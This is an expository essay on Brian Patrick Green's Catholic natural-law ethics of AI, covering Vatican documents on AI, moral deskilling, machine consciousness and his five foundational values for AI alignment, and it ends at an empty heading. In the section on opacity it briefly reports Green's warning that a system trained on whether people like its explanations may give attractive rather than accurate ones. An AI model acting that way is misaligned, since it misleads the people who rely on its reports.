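# Brian Patrick Green's Catholic ethics of artificial intelligence

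## Green's work and the Catholic ideas behind it

Brian Patrick Green is a Catholic ethicist who studies technology, particularly artificial intelligence (AI). He directs the work on technology ethics at the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics, which belongs to Santa Clara University, a Jesuit university in Silicon Valley. He teaches engineering students, works with technology companies on their ethical practices, and has collaborated since 2019 with the Vatican's office for culture. His training is in natural law, the view that reason can find basic moral norms by reflecting on human nature, without needing revelation. Thomas Aquinas gave the classic account of this view in the thirteenth century. A Catholic who holds it can make a moral case to people of any religion or none, and Green often does. His conclusions about AI may still depend on Catholic belief, and this has to be judged separately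 for each argument.

### From genetics to technology ethics

Green took his first degree in genetics at the University of California, Davis, and worked there in molecular biology before deciding that laboratory work did not suit him, as he told Charles Camosy in a 2019 interview for the Catholic news site Crux. He then spent two years teaching high school in the Marshall Islands, where the United States had tested nuclear weapons and where the sea is now rising over the land. In the same interview, he connected the islands' history with C. S. Lewis's remark that man's power over nature is really power that some people hold over others. He applies this idea to AI, arguing that machine learning needs huge data sets, expensive computing and rare talent, each of which tends to concentrate power in a few companies and governments, and that together they concentrate it faster.

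Green earned his master's and doctoral degrees in ethics and social theory at the Graduate Theological Union in Berkeley, according to his Markkula Center for Applied Ethics staff profile, *Brian Green*. The theology and religious studies departments he then applied to had no interest in technology. He recalled in AI and Faith's *Brian Green / Vatican Conference on AI and the Common Good* that he applied for perhaps fifty jobs and only Santa Clara's School of Engineering wanted him. He started teaching there in 2011, joined the Markkula Center in 2013 and took up his present post when the center created it in January 2018. So for most of his career his daily audience has been engineers, few of whom would accept an argument that starts from a papal document.

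*The Vatican and Artificial Intelligence* (Green, 2022) dates Green's connection with the Vatican to April 2019, when Bishop Paul Tighe, then secretary of the Pontifical Council for Culture, came to Santa Clara for a meeting of Chinese and Western scholars on AI. The two men then brought together scholars at Catholic universities and, separately, Catholic leaders in the technology industry. The scholars became the AI Research Group, which works under the auspices of the Holy See's Centre for Digital Culture and has produced two books that Green co-authored. *What Makes Us Human in the Age of AI?* (Straus, 2026) traces the group to Pope Francis, who asked Tighe to find out who was building AI and who was thinking seriously about its ethics. Tighe's own account starts a little earlier, with the Minerva Dialogues, small private conversations between people from Silicon Valley and Vatican officials.

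### The main concepts, applied to AI

Green's argument about disinformation is an example of natural law reasoning. He told Camosy that the most urgent AI problem of 2019 was the decay of the world's information system. He starts from the claim that human beings are by nature creatures who think and cooperate. Disinformation damages both abilities, so it harms something central to people, and those who build and govern social media ought to clean it up. A critic can dispute the factual step, or deny that harm to a natural ability is a moral matter, but cannot dismiss the argument as a point of doctrine, because nothing in it comes from scripture.

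In Catholic doctrine, human dignity is the worth every person has, whatever their abilities or usefulness, because God made them in his image. Hospitals, employers and courts put that dignity at risk when they let software reduce a patient, an applicant or a defendant to a data profile, a danger that Catholic Review's *‘Magnifica Humanitas’ and AI* singles out. Separating worth from ability matters more as machines improve, because if worth depended on performance, a capable program might outrank a person with dementia.

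The common good is the set of social conditions that let people flourish, both as groups and as individuals. Green illustrates it with the profit motive. He grants that greed drives useful innovation and that AI-targeted advertisements may tell people about products they need. But a company can also profit by using similar techniques to make an app addictive, which leads people to neglect their relationships and increases political polarization. He wants profit to serve social benefit, and he wants governments to compel companies to reform if they will not do so themselves.

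A virtue is a stable disposition to act well, which a person acquires by practice. A technology can weaken a virtue by reducing the time and occasions for practice, even if it forbids nothing. In the interview with AI and Faith, Green worried about addictive AI-powered games that "de-skill us away from social interaction". Prudence is the virtue of judging rightly what to do in a particular situation. For example, a care robot that lifts patients may free a nurse to sit and talk with them, or it may replace the only visitor a patient has. General principles are not enough to tell these cases apart, so someone has to examine each situation. The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a doctrinal note on AI, accordingly asks for judgment of individual applications "in particular contexts".

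Subsidiarity is the Catholic principle that decisions belong to the smallest and most local body competent to make them. A school and its parents can decide whether pupils may use a chatbot for homework. They cannot make a company with users in a hundred countries change its product, so that decision belongs to a larger body. In his conversation with Straus, Green calls for a rule that every bot must identify itself as a bot. Although this would require regulation, it is consistent with subsidiarity for the same reason.

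The technocratic paradigm is Pope Francis's name for the outlook that treats people and nature as material for technical control. He developed the idea in *Laudato Si'*, his 2015 encyclical on the environment. In a 2026 podcast from the magazine Comment, Green contrasted it with what Francis called a culture of encounter. A small example of the paradigm would be warehouse software that sets the pace of work from sensor data alone and gives workers no way to explain a bad day. The concept is a criticism of habits of mind, so a person can accept it and still welcome a great deal of technology. Green himself praised AI's uses in medicine and in exposing hidden bias.

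### Arguing with people who do not share the faith

Green thinks Catholic moral ideas can spread beyond the Church because, as he pointed out to Camosy, several already have: treaties that restrict weapons, just-war thinking in international relations, and the doctrine of double effect in medical ethics, which distinguishes harm that a doctor intends from harm that a doctor only foresees. Tighe made a similar point to Green about human rights, which a Christian and a humanist may justify differently while agreeing on a list of things nobody should do.

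In 2025, Rueda, Ausín and colleagues argued in *Why dignity is a troubling concept for AI ethics* that people use the word "dignity" vaguely and uncritically. They said it either rouses strong feelings and stops conversation or stands in for plainer values, such as equality, autonomy and the avoidance of harm, which should be named instead. They also called dignity a Western and Christian idea. Green replied the next month in *Is Dignity a Bad Idea for AI Ethics?*. Although he is a Catholic ethicist, he mentions the doctrine that humans are made in the image of God only when summarizing his opponents, and he defends dignity on other grounds.

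Green defends the concept of dignity against critics who would abandon it. He argues that a complex concept needs definitions and qualifiers, since nobody abandons "intelligence" or "ethics" for being hard to define. Every idea comes from somewhere, he adds, and a local origin does not stop other societies from adopting it. In human rights law, he says, dignity is a political term meant to help prevent atrocities, so those who would remove it should offer a replacement that works better. He also argues that the critics' own freedom of speech rests on the idea of dignity.

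The point about origins seems right, and it refutes the charge that dignity cannot be universal because it began in Christian Europe. The last point is weaker. People can rely on rights without relying on one particular justification of them, and Green's own example of the American Declaration of Independence, in which he finds dignity only implicitly, suggests that rights can be asserted without the word. The political defense also does not answer the practical complaint, because both sides of the debate over care robots appeal to dignity, and its record in preventing atrocities does not help in choosing between them. Green partly concedes this when he recommends adding qualifiers, because moral conclusions then depend largely on the qualifiers.

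The essay is good evidence that Green can defend dignity, a central Catholic concept, without Catholic premises. But the claim he defends is weaker than the Catholic one. He argues that believing in dignity is useful, whereas Catholics believe that people have dignity whether or not the belief is useful.

### A philosophy of nature for natural law

An argument from human nature also needs an account of nature, and Aquinas took his from Aristotle. Aristotle thought natural things have ends: an acorn tends toward being an oak, and an eye is for seeing. If human beings have ends too, we can say what a good human life is. Modern science mostly explains things without ends. Eyes see, for example, because animals that saw better left more offspring. Someone who thinks such explanations are complete has no reason to accept norms that a Thomist (a follower of Aquinas) draws from human purposes.

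In *Catholic Thomistic Natural Law and Terrence Deacon's Incomplete Nature*, a short article in *Theology and Science* for 2015, Green (2014) accepts the difficulty. He calls Thomistic natural law pre-scientific and says it needs an updated philosophy of nature before it can engage contemporary science. For this role he proposes the theory of Terrence Deacon, a Berkeley anthropologist who tries to explain in his book *Incomplete Nature* how purpose could arise in a material world that at first had none. It is a theory of emergence, in which new kinds of behavior appear when parts become organized in new ways, with no new ingredient.

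Deacon explains in stages how purpose arises. Left alone, physical differences even out. A hot cup cools, and a gas spreads through a room. Where energy keeps flowing, order can form by itself, as when a heated layer of liquid breaks into regular cells, but it disappears once the flow stops. Deacon then imagines two such processes that support each other. In one, a set of molecules speed up one another's formation. In the other, a by-product of that reaction assembles into a shell that keeps the molecules together. If the shell breaks, the molecules spill out, react again and rebuild it. This simple system acts to preserve its own organization, and things can go well or badly for it, which Deacon considers the beginning of purpose.

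Green seems drawn to the theory, which he describes as both neo-Aristotelian and well integrated with science. He concludes that if the two theories can be reconciled, natural law may have found the philosophy of nature it lacks, and he looks for points of discord as well as agreement. Two years later, in *Metaphysics, Theology, and Ethics*, Green (2016) replied to a further paper by Deacon and Tyrone Cashman. He praised their courage and then set out where he was confused or disagreed.

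Deacon's theory gives ends to bacteria as much as to people, and even if it succeeds completely, it does not show that anyone should respect those ends. To reach that conclusion, a Thomist adds a principle of practical reason, that one should do and pursue good and avoid evil, which a biologist's theory cannot supply. Deacon can offer only a reply to the charge that talk of natural purposes is unscientific from the start.

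Natural law has also tended to assume that human nature does not change. In *Transhumanism and Catholic Natural Law*, Green considers the possibility that technology will change it, and asks whether one could build a "dynamic ethic to fit a dynamic nature". Other Thomists answer such questions differently. *Transhumanism within the Natural Law* builds on the work of Green and the philosopher Jason Eberl, but criticizes their interpretations as too limiting.

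### The Church's documents on AI

Green thinks the Church came late to this subject. Aristotle distinguished reasoning about what is true, how to act and how to make things. Green told Camosy that Catholic thought had long attended to truth and action but had nearly ignored making. He credited Pope Francis with starting to correct this. Two documents are now the main context for Green's work.

The Vatican's Dicastery for the Doctrine of the Faith and Dicastery for Culture and Education jointly issued *Antiqua et Nova* (Latin for "ancient and new") on 28 January 2025. They addressed it especially to parents, teachers, pastors and bishops, but hoped for a wider readership. Its central argument distinguishes two meanings of "intelligence". AI researchers, it says, call a machine intelligent if it produces the right responses, however it produces them. Its example is the Turing test, which a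 machine passes when a person cannot tell its behavior from a human's. Human intelligence, it argues, belongs to the whole person. It includes an intuitive grasp of truth (*intellectus*) as well as step-by-step reasoning (*ratio*), and it develops through a body, relationships and a personal history. *Antiqua et Nova* concludes that AI can perform sophisticated tasks but cannot think.

If thinking is by nature the act of an embodied person seeking truth, as the note holds, then no improvement in performance could make a machine think, and the rapid progress of AI since 2025 doesn't count against the note's position. A functionalist will reply that the offices have settled the question by definition. Other claims in the note depend more on what AI can do. The offices write that AI "cannot currently replicate moral discernment", and "currently" allows that this may change. They also describe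 typical systems as narrow tools, each with its own specific function. That description was already out of date when the note was published, because a single language model could by then translate, answer questions and write computer programs. The offices also have a theological reason for defining intelligence broadly. They hold that intelligence is an essential part of how human beings bear God's image, so a narrower definition would let machines share in that image.

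Pope Leo XIV signed the encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* ("magnificent humanity") on 15 May 2026, according to the Vatican's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), the notice that accompanied its release ten days later. The date was the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's letter on workers and capital in the industrial age, and choosing it placed AI among the great questions of Catholic social teaching. The new encyclical is about safeguarding the human person. The Catholic Review lists the principles that Leo offers for judging AI: dignity, the common good, subsidiarity, solidarity, social justice and the universal destination of goods (the principle that the earth's resources are meant for everyone). Leo also observes that innovation is now driven by private, often transnational companies, some with more resources than many governments, which makes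 it harder to direct technology toward the common good. The Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *Man and AI?*, which introduces an interview with Green, identifies the letter's core conviction as the belief that AI may imitate human life but cannot replace it.

The documents differ in authority. An encyclical is a pope's own letter and one of the weightier forms of ordinary papal teaching. A note from Vatican departments ranks below it, although Francis approved *Antiqua et Nova*, as the magazine Commonweal reported, and so gave it some of his authority. Neither document defines a dogma. Catholics owe such teaching serious assent, but they may reasonably differ over how it applies to particular technologies, because those applications rest partly on facts that change. The doctrine office often writes notes to correct errors, but *Antiqua et Nova* has a different purpose, according to the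 commentary *AI and the Vatican*. In a piece also titled *Antiqua et nova*, Alexander Filipović, an ethicist at the University of Vienna, describes the note as a summary of what popes and Vatican bodies had already said about AI.

Green's own writings have none of this authority. In the interview with Green, Tighe described outside scholars as resources to help the Vatican shape its thinking, which is an advisory role. Green's essays for the Markkula Center carry the line "Views are his own." He reports Church teaching when he cites an encyclical, but applying it to a company or product is his judgment as a scholar, which another faithful Catholic may reject.

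### A short chronology

- 2018: Green publishes an article, under his name alone, that surveys twelve ethical questions about AI.
- 2023: Betty Li Hou and Green propose five foundational values for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as intended and in accord with suitable values. The AI Research Group's first book, *Encountering Artificial Intelligence*, comes out in the same year.
- 2026: The group publishes *Reclaiming Human Agency in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*. Green also takes part in a court brief and in meetings with the AI company Anthropic.

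## The 2018 article and the loss of moral skill

*Ethical Reflections on Artificial Intelligence* (Green, 2018), a survey published in the journal *Scientia et Fides*, contains many themes of Green's later work on AI. He wrote it for moral theologians and Christian ethicists, hoping to start a conversation among them. Its twelve topics are safety, transparency, evil uses, good uses, bias, unemployment, inequality, automated ethics and moral deskilling, robot consciousness and rights, dependency, social and psychological effects, and effects on the human spirit. Under evil uses, Green adopts the philosopher Hans Jonas's principle that humanity should exist, which matters more in his later work on alignment.

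Green later expanded the list to sixteen topics in *Artificial Intelligence and Ethics*, an update for the Markkula Center's website. He added environmental effects and superintelligence, and split two of the older topics. Comparing the two versions helps show which arguments depend on religion.

### How Catholic the article is

Green describes the 2018 article as framed "primarily philosophically", though in a way consistent with Christian theology. The description is accurate, since he never mentions natural law, human dignity or the common good in the body of the article, and he takes his account of virtue from Aristotle without bringing in Aquinas.

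Green draws explicitly on religion at a few points. He compares trust in God with trust in a navigation app, ranks love above intelligence "from a Christian perspective", and cites several biblical passages, including Deuteronomy's call to "choose life". The conclusion is the most religious part. He writes that AI will give people more of what they already want, so they need to ask what they should want. He answers with the commandments against coveting, which forbid even desiring what is evil. He then cites *Pacem in Terris*, the 1963 encyclical on peace in which Pope John XXIII called for a disarmament that would reach "men's very souls".

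A Stoic could accept much of this advice about desire, though not the authority behind it. The advice has limited practical use, because many people encounter AI through an employer or a government that bought it, and restraining their own desires won't change that.

When Green rewrote the survey for general readers, he left out the Bible, the comparison with God and the papal letter, but kept the arguments about opacity, deskilling and the treatment of robots. This is good evidence that those arguments do not depend on religious premises.

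### Opacity and trust

Green starts from the principle that nobody can judge a case without first knowing its facts. People often cannot see how systems that learn from data reach their decisions, so those who use them should assume a wider margin of error and take fewer risks. He recognizes that caution can also lead a person to reject a recommendation that looks bad but is good.

Asking the machine for its reasons may not help, because people may be unable to check them. Green cites a 13-gigabyte computer proof from 2014 on a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. He concludes that such explanations may be true but humans "will never know for sure". This goes too far for mathematics, where a small, well-understood program can check a proof that nobody could read. The worry is better founded for parole decisions and diagnoses, which have no comparable check.

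He proposes that AI systems keep a record of their reasoning and be able to explain it in plain language. An explanation should cover both the mechanism (which input produced the result) and the goal the system was pursuing. But he warns that if developers train a system on whether people like its explanations, it may learn to give attractive answers instead of accurate ones. He connects this with Goodhart's law, the rule that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

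Green then compares trust in AI to faith in God. Believers trust that what God is doing is right even though they cannot understand it, he writes, and people may come to relate to AI in a similar way. He borrows an example from Bishop Robert Barron, who noted that the app Waze may suggest a strange route that turns out to be better. Green limits the comparison by pointing out that Waze has blind spots and is a tool made by humans. Drivers can also test whether an app gets them there sooner, whereas a believer's trust in God does not rest on that kind of record. The comparison works as a warning against trusting a tool too completely, but the case for caution does not depend on it.

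### The deskilling argument

Moral deskilling is the loss of skill in moral judgment when machines make the decisions through which people would have practiced it. Green credits the idea to the philosopher Shannon Vallor, who wrote about it in 2015 and 2016. His version has four steps:

1. Good moral judgment requires experience. Following Aristotle, Green observes that children may be kind and well behaved but are not known for prudence, because there is too much they do not yet know.
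2. People gain this experience by making their own moral choices.
3. A machine that makes the choices for them removes the occasions for practice.
4. People who hand over too many choices may therefore stay morally immature.

Green writes that AI systems may be like children to us now but may soon be more like parents. In the update, he adds that if the adults who look after children and the elderly themselves depend on AI for guidance, no human adults will be left in the relevant sense. The loss would also come when human power is at its greatest.

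Green presents moral deskilling as a neglected side effect of building machines that can make moral decisions. Successfully aligning AI would therefore not remove the problem and might make it worse, because people delegate more readily to trustworthy machines.

The third step is the most doubtful. People get much of their moral experience from family, friends and colleagues, and a manager who lets software rank job applicants still has to deal with an angry brother. Dealing with him will help to preserve the manager's moral skill if such skill carries over from one part of life to another. If it doesn't, the manager may lose judgment about hiring but keep the rest. In neither case does delegating a few decisions turn an adult into a child. Green's conclusion requires delegation across most of life, and he does not say how much would be too much. That is easier now than in 2018, since the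 same chatbot can advise on both the applicants and the brother.

Green also considers whether AI could instead train people in virtue. Students might use virtual reality to practice moral decisions in hundreds of historical and fictional cases. Elsewhere in the article, he mentions that Ke Jie, the world champion of the board game Go, said after playing the program AlphaGo that he would use it as his teacher. Green wonders whether AI could teach theology and ethics too. A Go player can tell whether the lessons worked by winning or losing games, but moral training has no such score. Green doubts that AI would do better at it than people, who already do it badly.

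### What the AI Research Group added

The AI Research Group for the Centre for Digital Culture, a Vatican-sponsored group to which Green belongs, took up the argument in *Reclaiming Human Agency in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Green and Paul Scherz edited it and were its lead authors, with eleven contributing authors. The electronic edition came out in December 2025 and the paper edition in 2026. Since the members present it as a collaborative work, its claims belong to the group, even where Green has said similar things elsewhere.

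The group worries less than Green did in 2018 about losing skills in general. Few people regret that metalworking replaced flint shaping. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates worries that writing will spare people the mental effort a good life needs, and the group concludes from this that such losses are hard to judge in advance. It adds that Jesus was a carpenter and never developed most other technical skills.

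The group then sorts tasks by how cautious people should be about automating them. Tightening bolts on an assembly line calls for little caution, because the work is repetitive and leaves little room for judgment. Mental arithmetic calls for more, because the effort seems to benefit the mind. The group says people should never completely hand over tasks that require empathy, practical wisdom or critical thinking, because deskilling in these areas becomes "de-virtuing". For example, a student who has a chatbot write an essay loses practice in ordering ideas and disagreeing respectfully.

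AI can also add to what people can do. Satellites photograph the Earth's whole land surface every day, and only software can search so many images for signs of deforestation. Green himself gave the same example in the Comment podcast.

In the introduction, the group says it will deal with risks that others impose on people and leave aside cases where people choose to give up some control, such as riding in a self-driving car. This creates some tension in the book's plan, because the student with the essay chose to use the chatbot. Much of the moral deskilling that Green fears would also happen through many small, voluntary conveniences, and the group leaves the ethics of such choices for later work.

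### Evidence about skill

The group's evidence on deskilling concerns technical and mental skills. Pilots usually take off and land by hand, which keeps them in practice for emergencies. The group cites the 2009 loss of Air France Flight 447 as a case in which pilots were unprepared when they suddenly had to take control. It also cites a 2008 randomized trial in which reading and arithmetic exercises improved the mental functioning of healthy older people. It relies partly on journalism from 2025 for recent effects of AI, including a *Wall Street Journal* reporter's account of feeling that AI was "making me stupid" and magazine articles about college students who let chatbots do their writing.

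These sources give uneven support to the claim that unused skills decline. The trial shows that practice helps, but not that calculators harmed anyone. The journalism shows that some people notice a loss, without measuring how large or common it is.

None of this evidence measures moral judgment, and it may not apply there. A pilot learns at once that a landing was bad, but a manager may never learn that a dismissal was unfair, and practice without correction can strengthen a bad habit. A direct test would follow people who delegate moral decisions for several years, such as nurses or benefits officers, and compare their unaided judgment of hard cases with that of colleagues who did not delegate. The researchers would first have to agree on what counts as good judgment. Until someone does such a study, moral deskilling remains a plausible hypothesis, supported mainly by Aristotle's account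 of how people acquire virtue.

The group's chapter comes closer to the subject of moral skill when it discusses government. Officials who rely on an algorithm can blame it for a decision and end the conversation, so citizens lose the chance to appeal and officials no longer need to exercise judgment. The group treats American sentencing guidelines as an earlier example. Reformers wanted to restrict judges because different judges gave different sentences for the same crime. The group replies that most of the variation came from real differences between the crimes and from disagreement about the purpose of punishment.

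A defendant might still prefer the guidelines. Judges develop their judgment by sentencing people, and their mistakes harm those people. If an algorithm were reliably fairer, it would be hard to justify keeping a human in charge for the sake of the judge's character. A better reason, suggested by Green's example of the pilots, is that some people have to stay in practice so that somebody can decide well when the system fails. That reason applies most strongly where failures are likely or serious, and less to routine decisions that a person can easily reverse.

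### Machine consciousness

In 2018 Green called himself agnostic about whether a machine could be conscious. He was sure that developers would make machines that seem conscious, but he saw no reason to think that a close imitation of consciousness is real consciousness, just as forged money is not real money, however good the forgery. He allowed for exceptions such as synthetic rubies, which are real rubies because they have the same composition as natural ones, aluminum oxide. He doubted that consciousness could be duplicated in this way, but could not be certain.

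In Green's examples, money is genuine because of who issued it, and a ruby because of what it is made of. A functionalist would say that consciousness depends on neither origin nor material, and that anything organized in the right way would have it. Green's examples cannot refute this view, but they do show that convincing conversation is weak evidence of consciousness, since a chatbot may reproduce what people say without reproducing whatever makes them conscious.

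The AI Research Group for the Centre for Digital Culture took a similar position in *Encountering Artificial Intelligence* (2024), first released in December 2023. Green was a contributing author but not one of the four lead authors. The group responds to the philosopher John Danaher, who holds that if a robot consistently behaves like a friend, we have as much reason to call it one as we would a human. The group compares this to a visitor in a planetarium who believes she is looking at the night sky. Her belief may be justified, but it is wrong, and learning where she is should change her mind. Learning that a friend is a robot should likewise reduce our confidence, because the robot lacks the shared biology that helps us infer another person's feelings from behavior. The comparison is fair but limited, because we know what distinguishes a screen from the sky, while nobody knows which physical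 features consciousness requires. The group therefore declines to rule out machine consciousness.

The AI Research Group is firmer in the second book, saying that AI "lacks conscious interiority" and so cannot reflect on the meaning of its actions. The group applies its wider claim, that AI lacks responsible agency, only to present systems and the main current ways of building them. One of its supporting arguments is outdated, because it relies on the AI critic Gary Marcus's view that language models have no obvious way of making logical inferences, and such models now produce long and correct mathematical proofs. The argument from consciousness does not depend on Marcus's view, because a system could reason well without experiencing anything.

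Green's language has also become firmer. In a 2026 interview with the news site Decode39, he said that AI "will never truly be us" and that humans remain morally responsible for it. This is consistent with his earlier agnosticism, since even a conscious machine would not be human. He also told Comment that two neighboring paragraphs of *Magnifica Humanitas* are in tension. In the first, Pope Leo says that AI is changing fast and that we understand it poorly. In the second, he lists things that AI is not. Some readers saw a contradiction, but Green called it "a fruitful tension" between what changes and what does not.

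### How to treat robots

Green argues against mistreating humanlike robots, whether or not they are conscious, because people who practice cruelty become cruel. He thinks we can therefore know something about the character of people who abuse robots without knowing anything about the robots. In the update, he adds that if people come to think robots might deserve moral status, they should err on the side of granting it.

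The argument depends on the assumption that abusing a robot is practice in cruelty. This is not obvious, since actors play murderers without becoming murderous. The assumption is most plausible when the abuser enjoys the robot's apparent suffering. The argument also leaves out the harm to the robot, which is the most important consideration if robots can suffer.

In *Encountering Artificial Intelligence*, the AI Research Group extends the concern to people who treat their robots kindly. A companion robot is a product that its owner can adjust at will. The group fears that owning an apparent person like this accustoms people to something like slaveholding. It recalls Frederick Douglass's account of a mistress whose kindness turned to cruelty once she held him as property. It also cites experiments in which people who watched violence against a robot dinosaur reacted as if they were seeing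 torture, and in which highly empathetic people hesitated longest before striking a robot.

These experiments show that people respond emotionally to robots, but not that owning a robot changes how people treat each other, which is the claim at issue. Douglass's mistress owned a human being, so her case cannot show what happens when someone owns a machine that seems like a person.

### Work and human purpose

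Green asks what people will do if AI takes their jobs. He worries that people with free time and no purpose may turn to extremist movements, and connects this with the recent growth of nationalism and terrorism. The connection is speculative, since the one source he cites here is about YouTube's recommendations drawing viewers toward extreme material, which can also happen to people with jobs. He also concedes that many people, perhaps most, find meaning in family, religion, community or hobbies, as long as they are provided with food and housing.

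Green expects the owners of AI to collect money that once paid wages. One remedy is a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. He suggests two others. Governments could pay people to care for their neighbors, make art and improve their towns. Or they could set up a "universal payment-for-others", in which each person receives money from taxes on great wealth but can spend it only on other people's work or good deeds.

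The second proposal would reward care that markets underpay and let ordinary people decide what deserves a reward. But two friends could pay each other, which would turn the scheme into a basic income with more administration. People whom nobody likes might receive nothing. A basic income would protect them, so Green's proposal works better as an addition to a basic income than as a replacement.

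Green thinks caring work will remain human because no foreseeable AI can love us, and an imitation of love would be a "sham". He may be right about love, but a care home that wants to save money may still find the imitation good enough to replace human carers. The AI Research Group reports that many elderly people grew attached to Paro, a robotic seal, and told it their secrets.

If intelligence is what makes humans special, more intelligent machines would seem to make us second-class. Green's Christian answer is that the capacity "to love and be loved" matters more than the capacity to think. The words "be loved" include people who cannot love at the moment, such as someone in a coma, because anyone can be loved, and in Christian belief God loves everyone. Green's update keeps the emphasis on love but drops the reference to God. It speaks only of caring, compassion, kindness and love, so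 it no longer guarantees that everyone is loved.

Green returned to the subject after *Magnifica Humanitas* appeared. In the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *Are we Building Babel or Jerusalem?*, he says that talk of artificial general intelligence, a machine as capable as a human being, implies that the rest of us "get replaced". Green reads Pope Leo as rejecting that future and wanting technology that helps people build a better one together. Replacing a person can mean matching their worth or taking over their job. Even if Leo teaches that no machine has a person's worth, an employer who agrees can still give the person's job to a machine.

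Green told *Comment* that the encyclical exceeded his highest expectations, and that an ambassador at the United Nations in Geneva who had little sympathy for the Church was grateful for it. When people who work on policy asked him whether Pope Leo had made any recommendations, Green answered that Leo was writing more abstractly and that turning his ideas into policy was a job for others.

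## Five values for aligning AI

To align an AI system, engineers need a technical method for making it follow values, and someone has to choose the values. Green addressed the question of which values to choose in 2023 with Betty Li Hou, a graduate researcher at New York University. Their answer built on an idea from Hans Jonas that Green had used in his 2018 article.

### Why survival comes first

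Kant's categorical imperative, to act only on rules one could will everyone to follow, depends on there being people to follow it. Jonas concluded that another command must come first, that humanity must exist. In 2018 Green put the point as "No human; no ethics" and inferred that human survival must be the paramount goal of ethics.

He also explained why earlier moralists could take survival for granted. A mad Roman emperor had to march or sail his troops to his enemies, which limited the harm he could do. Nuclear weapons removed that limit. Green called AI an existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's survival, because it makes people more effective at whatever they choose to do, including evil. In that passage he worried mainly about people misusing it. He wrote that ethics needs humans, "or at least some material, free, and rational creatures", a qualification that causes problems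 later.

Hou and Green (2023), in *Foundational Moral Values for AI Alignment*, expand this single requirement into five.

| Value | What it covers | Where seeking the opposite leads |
|---|---|---|
| Survival | Food, shelter, health, protection from disasters | Extinction |
| Sustainable intergenerational existence | Having children and keeping the environment fit for them | Extinction when the present generation dies |
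| Society | Families, care for the sick, division of labor, trade | Collapse of supply chains and the death of the present generation |
| Education | Passing on skills and culture, in school and outside it | Death of the present generation, with no other to follow |
| Truth | Knowledge that is "true enough" to live by and teach | Early death, as people drink poison or walk off cliffs |

The values apply to groups, so a soldier may die for others and a nun may have no children, provided that humanity as a whole acts on all five. But Hou and Green hold a powerful AI system to the entire list because it could affect the whole species.

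### The argument from absurdity

A reductio ad absurdum supports a claim by showing that its denial leads to absurdity. Hou and Green give one for each value in an appendix. For survival, the steps are these:

1. Value exists only if someone is there to value things.
2. Humans are the only organisms known to make moral evaluations.
3. Suppose that people valued human extinction and sought it.
4. If they succeeded, nobody would be left to value anything.
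5. They would therefore be "valuing non-valuing", which Hou and Green call a contradiction.
6. So people must value survival.

Each of the other arguments adds a factual premise linking the opposite of its value to extinction. The premise about isolation is strong, since infants die without care and cities starve without deliveries. The premise about truth is weaker, because people have survived for most of history with false beliefs about the stars and the causes of disease. Hou and Green allow for this by distinguishing practical truths from theoretical ones, but their argument then justifies valuing knowledge of which berries are poisonous and gives little support to astronomy.

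### What Hou and Green changed in Aquinas

Hou and Green credit Aquinas with stating all five values in one short passage, which Green later identified as *Summa Theologiae* I-II, question 94, article 2. There Aquinas asks whether natural law contains several precepts or only one. He answers that there are several, all resting on the principle that one should do good and avoid evil. He then identifies human goods from people's natural inclinations, which he divides into three levels. Like everything that exists, people tend to preserve themselves. Like other animals, they mate and bring up their young. As rational beings, they are inclined "to know the truth about God, and to live in society".

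All five values are in Aquinas, but Hou and Green have changed several things. Most clearly, they replace the truth about God with truth about reality in general. Aquinas gives partial support for this change, because he adds that people should avoid ignorance. The change was also necessary because their proof appeals to survival. People who are wrong about God can still tell food from poison, so such a proof cannot show that they need to know the truth about God.

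The meaning of education has also changed. Aquinas's Latin word, *educatio*, means bringing up offspring, which he counts among the things nature has taught all animals. Hou and Green also include schooling, and say humans need education because, unlike other animals, they lack detailed instincts and need culture instead.

The largest change is in how the values are justified. Aquinas treats the basic precepts of natural law as self-evident, like the first principles of a proof in logic, and doesn't try to prove them. Hou and Green claim more when they call their values "demonstrable", so a reader can accept Aquinas's list and still reject their proof.

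### The theological version

A year later, Green presented the five values to the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on extreme risks from technology. *A Catholic Vision for a Positive Future* (Green, 2024) starts from the commandments to love God and neighbor. Green writes that God is existence itself, so loving God means willing to exist, and loving one's neighbor means doing what keeps people alive. He connects life in society with the Trinity, in which God is relational. He connects truth with love and with *Logos*, the Greek word for both "word" and "reason" that John's Gospel applies to Jesus. He also holds that evil rejects existence and so destroys itself.

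Green then repeats the reductio and says that "God has nothing to do with the proof", except that God created a universe in which proofs are possible. This is a fair description of the argument, since none of its premises mentions God and an atheist can check every step.

The theology does give a reason to think that existence is good, which the proof lacks. A person may accept that extinction would end all valuing and still ask why that would be bad. In the 2024 essay, Green can answer that existence is good because it comes from God, whereas in the paper with Hou his only reply is the charge of contradiction.

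Green follows Aquinas in holding that the general principles of natural law are the same everywhere, while specific ones may legitimately vary. He adds that people should respect even a mistaken conscience. He concludes that AI should respect freedom of speech and religion while recognizing that there are objective moral truths. For example, a person may argue that humanity should die out, but society may stop them from acting on the idea.

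### From values to a chatbot's answer

A value such as "society" is too abstract to train a chatbot on directly. Hou and Green therefore propose moving from foundational values to mid-level principles, and then to specific rules of the form "in X situation, do Y", which developers can use in training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and training favors the kinds they prefer. In Constitutional AI, a model judges answers against written principles, such as those in the constitution Anthropic wrote for its model Claude.

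Hou and Green place "helpful, harmless, honest", a standard AI developers already used, at the middle level. They object that the words alone are too vague, because a developer still has to say what counts as help or harm. The five values are meant to fill this gap.

Hou and Green do not work through an example, but suppose a man tells a chatbot that it understands him better than his sister does, and asks for help with a message ending all contact with her. If "helpful" means doing what the user asks, the chatbot writes the message. But Hou and Green want AI to help people form relationships with each other, and they warn against AI that replaces those relationships. A developer who agrees could count the loss of family ties as a harm and write a rule that when a user wants to give up a relative for the chatbot, it should ask what happened before drafting anything. The value of truth would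 support a second rule, that the chatbot should remind him it is a program. Raters would score sample answers by these rules, and training would make answers like the higher-scoring ones more common.

Now suppose the sister has been beating him. The chatbot should help him leave, but the developer cannot derive this from the five values, which concern what groups need to last. The developer needs a further principle about what one person may do to another. Hou and Green accept that the values need to be made more specific, and they advise organizations to develop careful procedures for writing specific rules. But the missing principle is a new value, and making the existing five more specific would not produce it.

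### The UN goals and company principles

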